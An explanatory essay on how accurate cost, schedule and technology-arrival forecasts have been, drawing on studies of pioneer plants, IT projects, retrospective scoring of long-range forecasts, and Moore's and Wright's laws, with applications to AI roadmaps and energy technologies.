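Most of the projects in these tables used technology that already worked somewhere. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) examines what happens when the technology has not yet been shown to work. The study, from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used confidential data from 34 companies on 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants, most of which were the first of their kind.

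The companies repeatedly underestimated what these plants would cost. People commonly blamed inflation, new regulations, strikes or bad weather, but Merrow and colleagues found that none of these was a main cause. Most of the variation in the errors came from how much the technology differed from that of earlier plants, how much the planners had settled about the site and related matters, and how complex the plant was. Planners could have known all of this early on and seen which estimates to distrust.

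More than half of the plants also missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. A plant that opens on time but can't make what its designers promised is still late for its customers. The same applies to an AI system that is released on schedule but can't yet do the job in the forecast.

Research and development on these plants took 25 months on average and construction took 24, but research ranged from zero to 170 months and construction from 4 to 53. Merrow and colleagues attribute most of this variation to the size and complexity of the projects, so it doesn't measure forecasting error. Still, the wider range for research suggests that its length is harder to limit. Flyvbjerg's figures start at the final investment decision, when most of the research on a power station or a railway is over, whereas much of the research in an AI roadmap may still lie ahead.

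### Self-deception, deliberate understatement and the lowest estimate

Planners may believe their low estimates, as the students in the planning-fallacy experiments did. The plants RAND studied fit this explanation, because private companies built them with their own money and had little reason to mislead themselves, though managers may still have misled their boards. IT projects fit less well, because the typical one doesn't go over budget. It would if nearly all planners were too hopeful. But the typical IT project does finish late, so planners may be more hopeful about time than about money.

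Other planners know their estimate is too low and use it to win approval. Former San Francisco mayor Willie Brown, quoted in strategy+business, advised digging a hole so big that "there's no alternative to coming up with the money to fill it in". The Olympics offer good evidence of this practice. Bids leave out inflation, which other large projects routinely include. The International Olympic Committee also pressed the organisers of the Tokyo Games to publish budgets below what experts expected. No Games has ever come in on budget, which would be surprising if the bidders were making honest mistakes.

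If deliberate understatement were the main cause everywhere, projects that need public approval should exceed their estimates by more than private ones. The evidence on this is mixed. In the 2022 sample of IT projects, public ones cost 2.1 times their estimates on average and private ones 1.4 times, but the medians were nearly the same (1.0 and 0.9), so a few very large overruns could explain the gap between the averages. In 2011, Flyvbjerg and Budzier found little difference between public and private projects.

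IT overruns didn't change significantly over the 13 years of the 2022 data. This lack of improvement is more suspicious, because people should learn from honest mistakes. However, someone who plans one large system every five years gets hardly any feedback to learn from.

A third explanation for overruns is that the lowest of several honest, unbiased estimates is usually too low. Suppose a job will really cost $100 million, and three firms' estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of $100 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. The lowest of the three will be, on average, 3 ÷ (2√π) = 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, or about $83 million. The chance that it is below the true cost is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. A buyer who always accepts the lowest estimate will pay about 20 percent more than expected (100 ÷ 83).

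More competition makes the problem worse. With ten estimates, the lowest averages 31 percent below the true cost. If the firms share the same mistaken assumptions, their estimates will be closer together and choosing the lowest will add less error, but all the estimates will still contain the error from those assumptions.

This effect could account for the whole average overrun on roads or fossil-fuel plants, but it can't plausibly account for all of nuclear power's, which is 120 percent. The lowest of three unbiased estimates would produce an average overrun that large only if the estimates' standard deviation were about 64 percent of the true cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure overruns from the investment decision, partly to keep contractors' low bids out of their figures. But owners also choose among projects, and the project that looks like the best value is more likely than the others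 to have a low estimate.

The same thing happens with dates. If three teams in a company each give an honest estimate of when they could deliver a system, and the manager picks the team with the earliest date, that team will probably be late. A journalist who compares several companies' roadmaps and reports the most exciting one makes a similar selection.

All three explanations imply that estimates should be corrected in the same direction, and a record of past overruns includes the effects of all three. How to prevent the next overrun depends on its cause. Better information may help a planner who is honestly mistaken, but it won't help one who wants a low figure. A buyer who chooses the lowest estimate can correct for that choice without doubting anyone's honesty.

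### Why sectors differ

Solar farms usually meet their budgets, while nuclear plants almost never do. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the difference comes from modularity, which means building from units that depend little on one another. A solar farm consists of many thousands of identical panels. A fault in one panel doesn't affect the others, and the crew gets better with practice. This repetition probably also helps make solar power cheaper. Most nuclear plants are largely one-offs, and a problem in one part can delay the rest.

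Their explanation for the fat tail in IT is similar. In the 2022 study they simulated systems whose components depend on one another, so a fault in one could set off a chain of faults in others. Most chains stopped quickly, but occasionally one spread through much of the system. A process like this can produce many projects close to budget and a few disasters, even when the planners have no bias.

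To test the theory across sectors, Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared solar, transmission, wind and pipeline projects, which they classed as modular, with the other 19 project types. The modular projects had a mean overrun of 12 percent and a tail exponent of 2.63, compared with 54 percent and 0.97 for the others.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The four modular types are also the four with the smallest overruns in the researchers' table, and there is no accepted way to measure modularity independently of the results. IT projects also make up just over half of the comparison group. Since IT alone has an exponent of 1 or less, the 0.97 may mostly reflect IT rather than a general property of one-off projects.

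Size and duration could also explain why modular projects overrun less. Sovacool and Ryu found that cost overruns rose sharply in energy projects above 1,561 megawatts, and few solar farms are that big. In the 1,355 public IT projects, each extra year added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk. Modular projects tend to be small and quick, so it is hard to separate these effects from the effect of modularity. In the same IT sample, about a quarter of standard software projects went badly over budget, compared with 18 percent of custom ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if standard products reduced overruns. But buying a standard product doesn't make a project modular if buyers then have to connect it to all their other systems.

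AI projects combine repeated, standard work with work that has no precedent. A data centre holds thousands of identical chips, so its builders may overrun as little as solar developers do. A training method that nobody has tried at full scale is more like a pioneer plant. When a roadmap depends on both, the part without a precedent is more likely to cause delay.

### The belief that a project is unique

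IT projects tend to go further over budget when their leaders consider them unique, which planners often give as a reason not to compare their project with others. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (*Uniqueness Bias*, 2024) asked the leaders of 219 IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with about five more percentage points of cost overrun. Projects rated ten had a 37 percent risk of going at least 76 percent over budget, compared with 1 percent for those rated one.

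The researchers then looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated seven or more, and found them for all 59. One manager gave the top rating to a standard warehouse package because nobody had installed it in the Czech Republic, although the company was already running it at nearly 1,000 other sites.

The leaders gave their ratings after the projects had finished, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out statistically. They also found no link between the ratings and delay, though only 108 projects had usable dates. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people overlook precedents than that doing so delays projects.

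A project with no close precedent can still be checked against overruns in more familiar kinds of projects. A Swedish official once asked Flyvbjerg what it would cost to decommission the country's nuclear plants. Flyvbjerg said he couldn't help, because hardly anyone had decommissioned one. The official noticed that consultants had put the risk of an overrun below the historical risk for roads and railways, which people have been building for centuries. That made no sense, so the official proposed using the transport figures as a minimum, and Sweden adopted the approach.

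The same method works for an AI laboratory's two-year roadmap. A system that nobody has built before should be at least as hard to schedule as an ordinary government IT project, which typically takes 1.24 times as long as planned, so the minimum estimate is about 30 months. If the project goes as badly as the worst sixth of IT projects, which take almost 1.7 times as long as planned, it will take about 40 months. Both estimates are for this laboratory's own system, and a rival may finish sooner.

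## Check an arrival date against past long-range forecasts

The best way to check an outsider's date for a technology's arrival is to look at how similar forecasts turned out in the past. Several researchers have checked which predictions from the 1960s to the 1990s came true.

### How researchers score old forecasts

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes the procedure in most detail. Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, did the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far it could trust long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy picked 17 documents, including a 1964 RAND study and two NASA reports from the 1970s. One contained no forecasts of its own. From the other 16, Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects such as population and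 the economy as well as technology. The team then searched for evidence of whether and when each event had happened. It was able to settle 435 forecasts, and it excluded the 12 with the largest errors from its statistical tests.

A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was a hit if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. A hit therefore has a duration ratio between 0.7 and 1.3.

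Every step involves judgement, including choosing the documents and deciding which statements are forecasts. Mullins's team counted "likely" as a prediction that the event would happen, but excluded statements that used "could" or "may". They took "soon" to mean one to five years and "significant" growth to mean more than 15 percent.

Whoever scores a forecast also has to decide what the forecaster meant. In 1964, the RAND experts predicted that the military would use a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The bazooka had existed since 1942, so they presumably meant something else. About 41 percent of the settled forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation, and only 22 percent needed none.

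The team also read "by 2000" as "in 2000". If someone predicted in 1967 that a device would exist by 2000 and it appeared in 1980, the team scored the forecast as a miss, with a date 20 years too late, even though the forecaster could fairly call it correct.

### Forecasts about computing did best

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, used a simpler rule. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Eight judges rated each one for Albright on a five-point scale. A forecast passed if its average rating fell within the top two grades, which were for predictions that had come true.

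About 45 percent of the 100 forecasts passed, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. About 80 percent passed in computers and communication, but no more than about 50 percent did in any other field, including transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace. The judges gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of satellite broadcasts to the home and widespread business use of computers, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

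Albright attributes the difference to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computing and communications equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper, so a forecaster could ask what people would do with more of it, while there was no comparable trend in hibernation.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but notes that they gave odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83 percent, to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They must therefore have thought the first 100 were likelier than that.

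*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) shows the same gap between computing and other fields. Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. A technology counted as existing if somebody had built a complete system and shown in tests that it worked, even if no army had adopted it. Judges could give partial credit.

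The average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Predictions about weapons that fire at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that arrived without being predicted, so a high score doesn't mean the forecasters foresaw most of what was coming.

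Japan has the largest collection of long-range forecasts. Since 1971 it has surveyed experts about every five years with the Delphi method, in which respondents see a summary of everyone's answers and may then revise their own. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that expert panels later judged about 70 percent of the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys to have come true at least partly. A high share of the information technology topics had come true in full. Health, life science and the environment did well if partial successes count, while transport and energy did badly.

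These researchers used different forecasts, judges and rules, so computing's advantage is probably real. The advantage is in predicting whether a technology will arrive by a given date or at all, which is easier than predicting the year it will arrive.

### The scoring rule can matter more than the forecasts

The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86 percent of his predictions were accurate. The software engineer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list cited to support that claim and judged 7 percent of its predictions accurate.

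The higher figure comes from a count of 147 predictions, of which 115 were rated correct and 12 "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Removing those 12 lowers the score only to 78 percent, so leniency about dates explains little of the gap. Most of the gap must come from how closely events have to match a prediction's wording, though the Wikipedia list may not contain exactly the same 147 predictions.

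Luu gives an example of loose matching involving another futurist, Buckminster Fuller, who predicted an accounting system in which wealth would really be energy. Some people credit Fuller with predicting Bitcoin because producing bitcoins uses electricity. Luu gives him no credit for this, since Bitcoin has almost none of the properties Fuller described.

Other collections of forecasts also have a strict score and a generous one:

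| Forecasts | Strict score | Generous score | What the generous score adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100, regraded by Hines | 49% | 74% | Near misses |
| Military technology in 2020 | 76% | 89% | Any prediction that pointed to a promising area of research |
| Japan's fifth survey, after almost 20 years | 10% | 68% | Topics that had partly come true |
| Kurzweil | 7% | 86% | Mostly looser matching |

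Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, regraded Kahn and Wiener's list by himself and deliberately graded strictly. His score was within a few points of the Albright panel's, so graders can agree quite well if they are equally strict. Self-assessment is a bigger worry. *2015 Technology Predictions* (Van de Casteele, 2016) scored an earlier year's forecasts by the technology commentator Mark Anderson at around 60 percent, while his advertised success rate was 94 percent.

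The Japanese figures depend most on partial success. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) found that after about 20 years, 28 percent of the first survey's topics had fully come true, but only 10 percent of the fifth's. The share that had come true at least partly barely changed, at 64 and 68 percent. The panels were very generous in counting some topics as partial successes. For example, they decided that by the end of 2009 researchers had partly developed AI that mimics the brain's thought processes, which the experts had expected in 2017. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covered 1,596 topics from the fifth to seventh surveys and again found that about 70 percent had come true at least partly.

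A high score can also come from easy predictions. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, mostly for conservative bets against other people's wild claims. That record is little evidence of how accurately Caplan could predict when a new technology will arrive.

### Method and horizon

The table shows how the main forecasting methods did in Mullins's study. The last column covers only events that had happened by the time of the study.

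| Method | Forecasts | Hits | Event had happened | Average error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting numerical trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 0.6 years too early |
| Judging trends without numbers | 36 | 42% | 69% | 0.4 years too late |
| Computer or mathematical models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 1.4 years too late |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 0.8 years too late |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 33% | 6.3 years too late |

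Trend forecasts' large lead over expert opinion may be due to the documents the forecasts came from rather than the methods. Almost all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, and all the forecasts in the second row came from a single NASA report. NASA's two reports supplied 65 forecasts, and 34 were hits. If all 65 were about technology, the remaining technology forecasts had a hit rate of only 21 percent, compared with 37 percent for all technology forecasts.

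Mullins calculates that guessing dates at random would also produce hits 21 percent of the time. The statistical test doesn't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat guessing, including the experts, who had hits 17 percent of the time. The test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that the experts were worse isn't evidence that they were better.

Studies disagree on whether forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department and found that short-range forecasts were more accurate. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39 percent of that study's forecasts up to ten years ahead were hits, compared with 14 percent of longer ones. In Mullins's study, which used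 the same 30 percent rule, the hit rate was 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 37 percent beyond that.

The steady hit rate makes the longer forecasts look better than they were, because the rule allows them bigger errors. A ten-year forecast can miss by three years and still count as a hit, while a thirty-year forecast can miss by nine. Mullins calculated that a random date would be a hit 12 percent of the time at ten years and 32 percent at thirty. The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as chance, while those more than 20 years ahead did little better. However, when Mullins plotted the errors in years for events that had happened, they didn't grow noticeably with the length of the forecast.

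The 30 percent rule also explains most of the difference between the 14 percent for long-range forecasts in the first Bryce study and the 76 percent for the military ones. Kott and Perconti's judges asked only whether a technology existed by 2020. They counted a weapon that arrived in 2003 as a full success, but under the 30 percent rule, a 1996 forecast that it would arrive in 2020 would miss by a wide margin.

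### Which way the dates missed

Both Bryce studies, one by Fye and colleagues and the other by Mullins, found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it.

A serious weakness of Mullins's result is that the errors in years leave out 187 of the 423 events (44 percent), because those had not happened. Most of those forecasts had target dates around 2000 or earlier, so if the events ever do happen, the dates were too early. If we count all 187 as too early and split the other 236 evenly, about 72 percent of the forecasts were too early. That figure is rough, because some of the forecasts were about population or economic output and may have been wrong in ways that have little to do with timing, but it is far from an even split.

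Reading "by 2000" as "in 2000" creates an error in the other direction, because it makes some correct forecasts look too late. Mullins left out 12 forecasts as extreme. Nine of them counted as too late, including five for events that had supposedly happened before the forecast. The researchers probably misunderstood what at least some of these forecasters meant.

Albright's method and Kott and Perconti's can detect only forecast dates that were too early. Judges who check a list in 2000 count everything that hasn't arrived as a miss, but they don't distinguish something that arrived in 1970 from something that arrived in 1999. We therefore know that in every field except computing, about half or more of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were too early, but not whether their computing forecasts were on time or much too late.

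The economist John Kay argues that anyone who projected the pace of change of the mid-1960s forward would have overestimated progress in materials, transport, drugs and everyday life, as the Hudson Institute did, and underestimated it only in electronics. This fits Albright's results, but it is a commentator's impression rather than a count of dates.

The Japanese surveys provide the best evidence that experts' dates can be too late. The panels did not compare predicted and actual years, because it is often hard to say exactly when a topic came true. But Yokoo reports that after about 20 years, 20 to 30 percent of the topics that experts had expected to take longer had already come true at least partly. In the 1992 survey, experts expected 46 life-science topics to come true after 2010, and 29 of them had done so at least partly by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics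 came true earlier than expected.

In a survey published in 1997, experts predicted that researchers would be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. Just after they answered, in February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. Yokoo points out that a Delphi survey reports the median answer, which may hide the answers of the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

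Yet in the same branch of science, some forecast dates keep moving later. In 1977 the experts expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993, 16 years away. In later surveys, the expected date moved to around 2000 and then to 2007 or later. By the 2009 survey, they expected a drug to exist in 2023 and to be in general clinical use in 2032, 23 years away. So you can't tell which way to correct a forecast just from knowing that it's about medicine.

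Fusion power is the best-known example of a technology whose predicted arrival keeps moving back. Physicists have worked on it since the middle of the last century, and no power station yet sells electricity from it. If someone predicted in 1976 that fusion would supply power by 2000, the duration ratio in 2026 is already 50 ÷ 24, or about 2.1, and still rising. But fusion is famous because it is late, so comparing a new technology only with fusion assumes that the new technology will be late too.

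The Japanese energy topics are a fairer comparison, since the experts chose them before anyone knew what would happen. The experts' dates also seem to have been too early, since few of the forecasts came true and almost nothing arrived early. Cost and technical difficulty were both major obstacles. Kahn and Wiener made a similar error about nuclear power when they expected countries to build fast-breeder reactors widely in the 1980s and 1990s.

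### Whether experts give earlier dates

Specialists might give earlier dates than other people because they want their own field to succeed, or later ones because they know the difficulties. The evidence on this is poor. In Mullins's study, 39 of the 58 expert forecasts were about events that had still not happened, and the dates for the other 19 were too late by about six years on average. So the experts seem to have been too early about most events and too late about many of the rest. The lateness may be partly overstated, since the RAND study included a forecast of something like the bazooka, which already existed.

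Even the evidence that experts are good at predicting whether something will happen is mixed. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts came true more often than those from other methods, though not when predicted. In Mullins's later study, expert forecasts came true less often than those from any of the other four main methods.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the specific subject made no difference. People who predicted that things would stay the same were no more accurate than people who predicted change, so assuming no change isn't a safe default.

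None of these researchers asked specialists and outsiders to predict when the same technology would arrive and then waited to see who was closer. Their results are a reason not to trust a date just because a specialist gave it, but they don't show that a specialist's date should be moved earlier or later.

### Apply the record to a new date

Suppose a researcher predicts in 2026 that by 2046 AI systems will be able to do any job that a plumber can do. A margin of 30 percent, or six years, gives a range of 2040 to 2052. In Mullins's study, only about a third of past forecasts were accurate to within that margin. If the researcher is 80 percent sure of that range, the record suggests that the range should be much wider.

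It is harder to decide whether to move the midpoint. Part of the prediction is about software, where forecasters have usually been right about what would arrive. These studies give no reason to move that part later, and if Kay is right about electronics, the date predicted for it may already be too late. The rest depends on machines that can work in cramped and unfamiliar buildings. Forecasts about physical technology have more often been too early, so this is the part to question first. But no study here gives a reliable average ratio for either part. Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study to find out how far it could rely on long-range forecasts, and found the results difficult to learn from.

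## Check a cost or performance forecast against past trends

Albright thought forecasts about computing did well because computers were already getting steadily cheaper. Forecasts that extend a trend like this are easier to test than forecasts of when a technology will arrive, because a new cost figure comes out almost every year. The past trend also gives some idea of how far off the forecast is likely to be.

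### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any rule in which a technology improves by a steady percentage each year. If a product costs $100 and gets 10 percent cheaper every year, it will cost about $35 in ten years.

Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, ties cost to production instead of the calendar. Each doubling of cumulative production (all the units ever made) cuts the cost by the same percentage:

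cost = *a* × (cumulative production)^−*b*

The learning rate, 1 − 2^−*b*, is the fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* puts it at 28 percent for battery packs and reports that production has grown by 60 percent a year. If cumulative production grows that fast too, it doubles about every 18 months, and batteries get about 20 percent cheaper each year. As long as growth is steady, the two laws give the same forecast. But if growth slowed to 20 percent a year, Wright's law would give a fall of only about 8 percent a year, while Moore's law would still give 20 percent.

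Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such laws on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them adds little evidence for a forecast.

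### How far a trend forecast is likely to miss

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out the likely error of a Moore's law forecast. They take the logarithm of cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line, and model it as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks don't fade, so if a shortage makes solar panels unexpectedly expensive this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price instead of assuming that prices will return to the old line.

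To make a forecast, you average the last *m* yearly changes and extend that average *h* years from the latest cost. The result can be wrong for two reasons. First, there will be *h* new shocks. If they are independent and each has a standard deviation of *K*, their sum has a variance of *hK*². Second, the average change is only an estimate, with a variance of *K*²/*m*, and extending it over *h* years multiplies that variance by *h*². Adding the two gives

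error variance = *K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

Farmer and Lafond also multiply by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) to allow for having to estimate *K* from the same few years.

Suppose you have ten yearly changes, want a forecast ten years ahead, and *K* is 0.15, roughly the figure for solar panels. The variance is 0.0225 × 20 = 0.45, and the standard deviation is 0.67. Since these are logarithms, one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.67, or 1.96. About two times in three, the actual cost should be between half and double the forecast.

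The table gives the same one-standard-deviation factor for other cases, still with *K* at 0.15.

| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 10 yearly changes | 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past dates of the costs of 53 technologies, ranging from transistors to Japanese beer. Each forecast used only the five most recent changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the average squared error was about twice as large as it implies. This is probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks aren't independent. Allowing for this raises the factor in the example from 1.96 to about 2.4. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of this effect to match the errors they had found, so the good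 fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no clear bias. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast, so the forecast dates were too early, though there was much less data for those periods.

The 53 technologies exclude 13 others, including nuclear electricity, that showed no reliable improvement over their full records. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies to exclude. The error formula therefore suits a technology that will keep improving, and probably understates the risk for one whose trend is about to stop.

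The factor of 1.96 is equivalent to an error of almost seven years in predicting when solar panels will reach a given cost, because they get only about 10 percent cheaper each year. Transistor costs fell by about 40 percent a year with a scatter of 0.24. Their ten-year error is larger, a factor of 2.9, but is equivalent to only about two years. When a trend is fast, a forecaster can be badly wrong about the cost in a given year and still be nearly right about when it will reach a given level.

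Farmer and Lafond also forecast future costs for solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. They expected the cost to keep falling by roughly 10 percent a year, to about $0.30 in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the typical 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. Panels reached that cost about two and a half years ahead of the trend, which is well within the forecast's margin of error.

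### Experts did worse than trends

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked experts' forecasts and trend forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts' starting point. The trend forecasts' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The trend forecasts' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre involved in the study.

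But both methods gave costs that were too high for five of the six technologies, and so dates that were too late. This is weak evidence of a general bias, because all six belong to one sector, where Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies and market forces sped up progress. The long-range forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's broader sample erred slightly in the other direction. The two studies are evidence for using a trend over asking experts, but they don't justify moving every trend forecast earlier or later.

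Some of the experts' errors were very large. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts in which battery packs reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour around 2050. Packs were already that cheap in 2024.

*Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*, by Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, describes a 2015 survey of 163 wind experts, whose central forecast was that wind power would become 24 to 30 percent cheaper by 2030. Onshore wind power became 28 to 36 percent cheaper between 2014 and 2019. The experts had expected a fall of that size to take about 16 years, but it took about five, a duration ratio of 0.3.

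A trend forecast would have missed this too. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) estimates that onshore costs fell two to four times as much per doubling of production in those five years as they had over the long term. Possible reasons include competitive auctions, larger turbines and low interest rates. When the researchers repeated their survey in 2020, with 140 experts, the new forecasts for 2050 were about half the old ones in dollars, mostly because the experts started from a lower cost. The percentage fall they expected by 2050 was similar, at 37 to 49 percent compared with 35 to 41 percent in the first survey.

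### Official forecasts of solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, underestimated for years how much solar power countries would install. In 2015 the world added a record 153 gigawatts of renewable capacity of all kinds. The IEA then forecast 148 gigawatts for 2016, 134 for 2017 and 131 for 2018, according to Carbon Brief, but growth continued. For solar, according to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then forecast that installations would stay at about that level.

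Greenpeace's projections were also too low, according to a later Carbon Brief article, so hostility to solar power can't be the whole explanation. Commercial forecasters had little incentive to guess low either, but in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected solar installations to level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts a year through 2024. PV Tech reports that installations soon passed that level, reaching about 135 gigawatts. Official US forecasts of wind power were even further off. Boston University's *Signs of Hope?* notes that US wind capacity in 2020 was 16 times the main forecast from 2000 and four times the most ambitious one.

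Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University, writing in pv magazine, report on a study of all the IEA's annual outlooks from 1993 to 2022. The IEA projected total energy demand mostly accurately but greatly underestimated solar power. In its most ambitious 2022 scenario, solar installations peaked at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040. The world installed 605 gigawatts in 2025 by the IEA's count, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and 664 by an industry count that PV Tech reports. Pielke (2025), in *Hits and Misses*, cautions that such scenarios aren't predictions, because they describe what might follow from certain policies or goals. Even so, the world roughly reached the ambitious scenario's peak 15 years early.

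The flat forecasts may now be turning out right. TaiyangNews reported that in October 2025 the IEA expected almost 600 gigawatts of new solar that year, which was accurate, and just over 500 in 2026. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) also forecasts a drop, the first since 2018, because of policy changes in China, the United States and Pakistan. The head of the International Renewable Energy Agency mainly blames power grids that can't carry all the new electricity, according to Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time*.

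Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) reports the IEA's latest forecast of 3,600 gigawatts of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031. That averages 600 gigawatts a year, about the same as in 2025. Nobody knows yet whether the IEA is underestimating growth again, but anyone who raised its 2026 forecast to correct for its past errors would probably have made it less accurate.

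Wind forecasts may now need different treatment too. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into parts and found that turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper a year since 1980, while the cost of installing and connecting them hasn't fallen in almost three decades. If these trends continued and each part made up half the total today, the total would fall by 2 percent in the first year and more slowly after that, and it could never fall below half its present level. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and solar about $8, or $12 to $15 if solar installations slow down and costs follow Wright's law.

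### Declines that did not come

Nuclear power became two or three times as expensive after the first commercial plant opened in 1956, though many people had expected it to get cheaper. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Extending the past trend would have helped, because costs were rising while forecasters predicted a fall that had not begun.

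The IEA's solar forecasts were too low, but it didn't underestimate every technology. *IEA World Energy Outlook*, Teske's review of the outlooks from 2000 to 2020, concludes that the agency overestimated the role of both nuclear power and carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. Carbon capture was new, like solar power, so a general distrust of new technology doesn't explain the low solar forecasts.

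Green hydrogen is made by splitting water with renewable electricity, and there has been too little production to establish a trend. Hydrogen projects, like carbon-capture projects, had significant cost and time overruns in Sovacool and Ryu's data. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasts for electrolysers, the machines that split the water, can differ widely even with the same learning rate, depending on which past production counts. Suppose manufacturers have built 8 gigawatts of electrolysers, including 1 gigawatt of a new type, and then build 8 more gigawatts of the new type. If they learn from every electrolyser, cumulative production has doubled once, and a 20 percent learning rate cuts the cost by 20 percent. If they learn only from the new type, cumulative production has grown ninefold, and the cost falls by about half.

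A trend forecast also failed in computing. People extended Moore's law to computing speed, which they expected to double every 18 months. That speed came partly from the clock rate, the number of steps a processor takes each second. The clock rate stalled at just under four gigahertz around 2004 because faster chips produced too much heat. It less than doubled over the next 20 years, whereas doubling every 18 months would have raised it about ten-thousandfold. Meanwhile, manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on each chip and used them to build several processors side by side. Extending past trends would therefore have predicted these chips' transistor counts well but their clock rates very badly.

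### What the successful trends had in common

Solar panels and batteries are modular, while most nuclear plants aren't. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest a related reason why wind differs from solar. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, but wind turbines have grown and become harder to install, which may cancel out what installers have learned.

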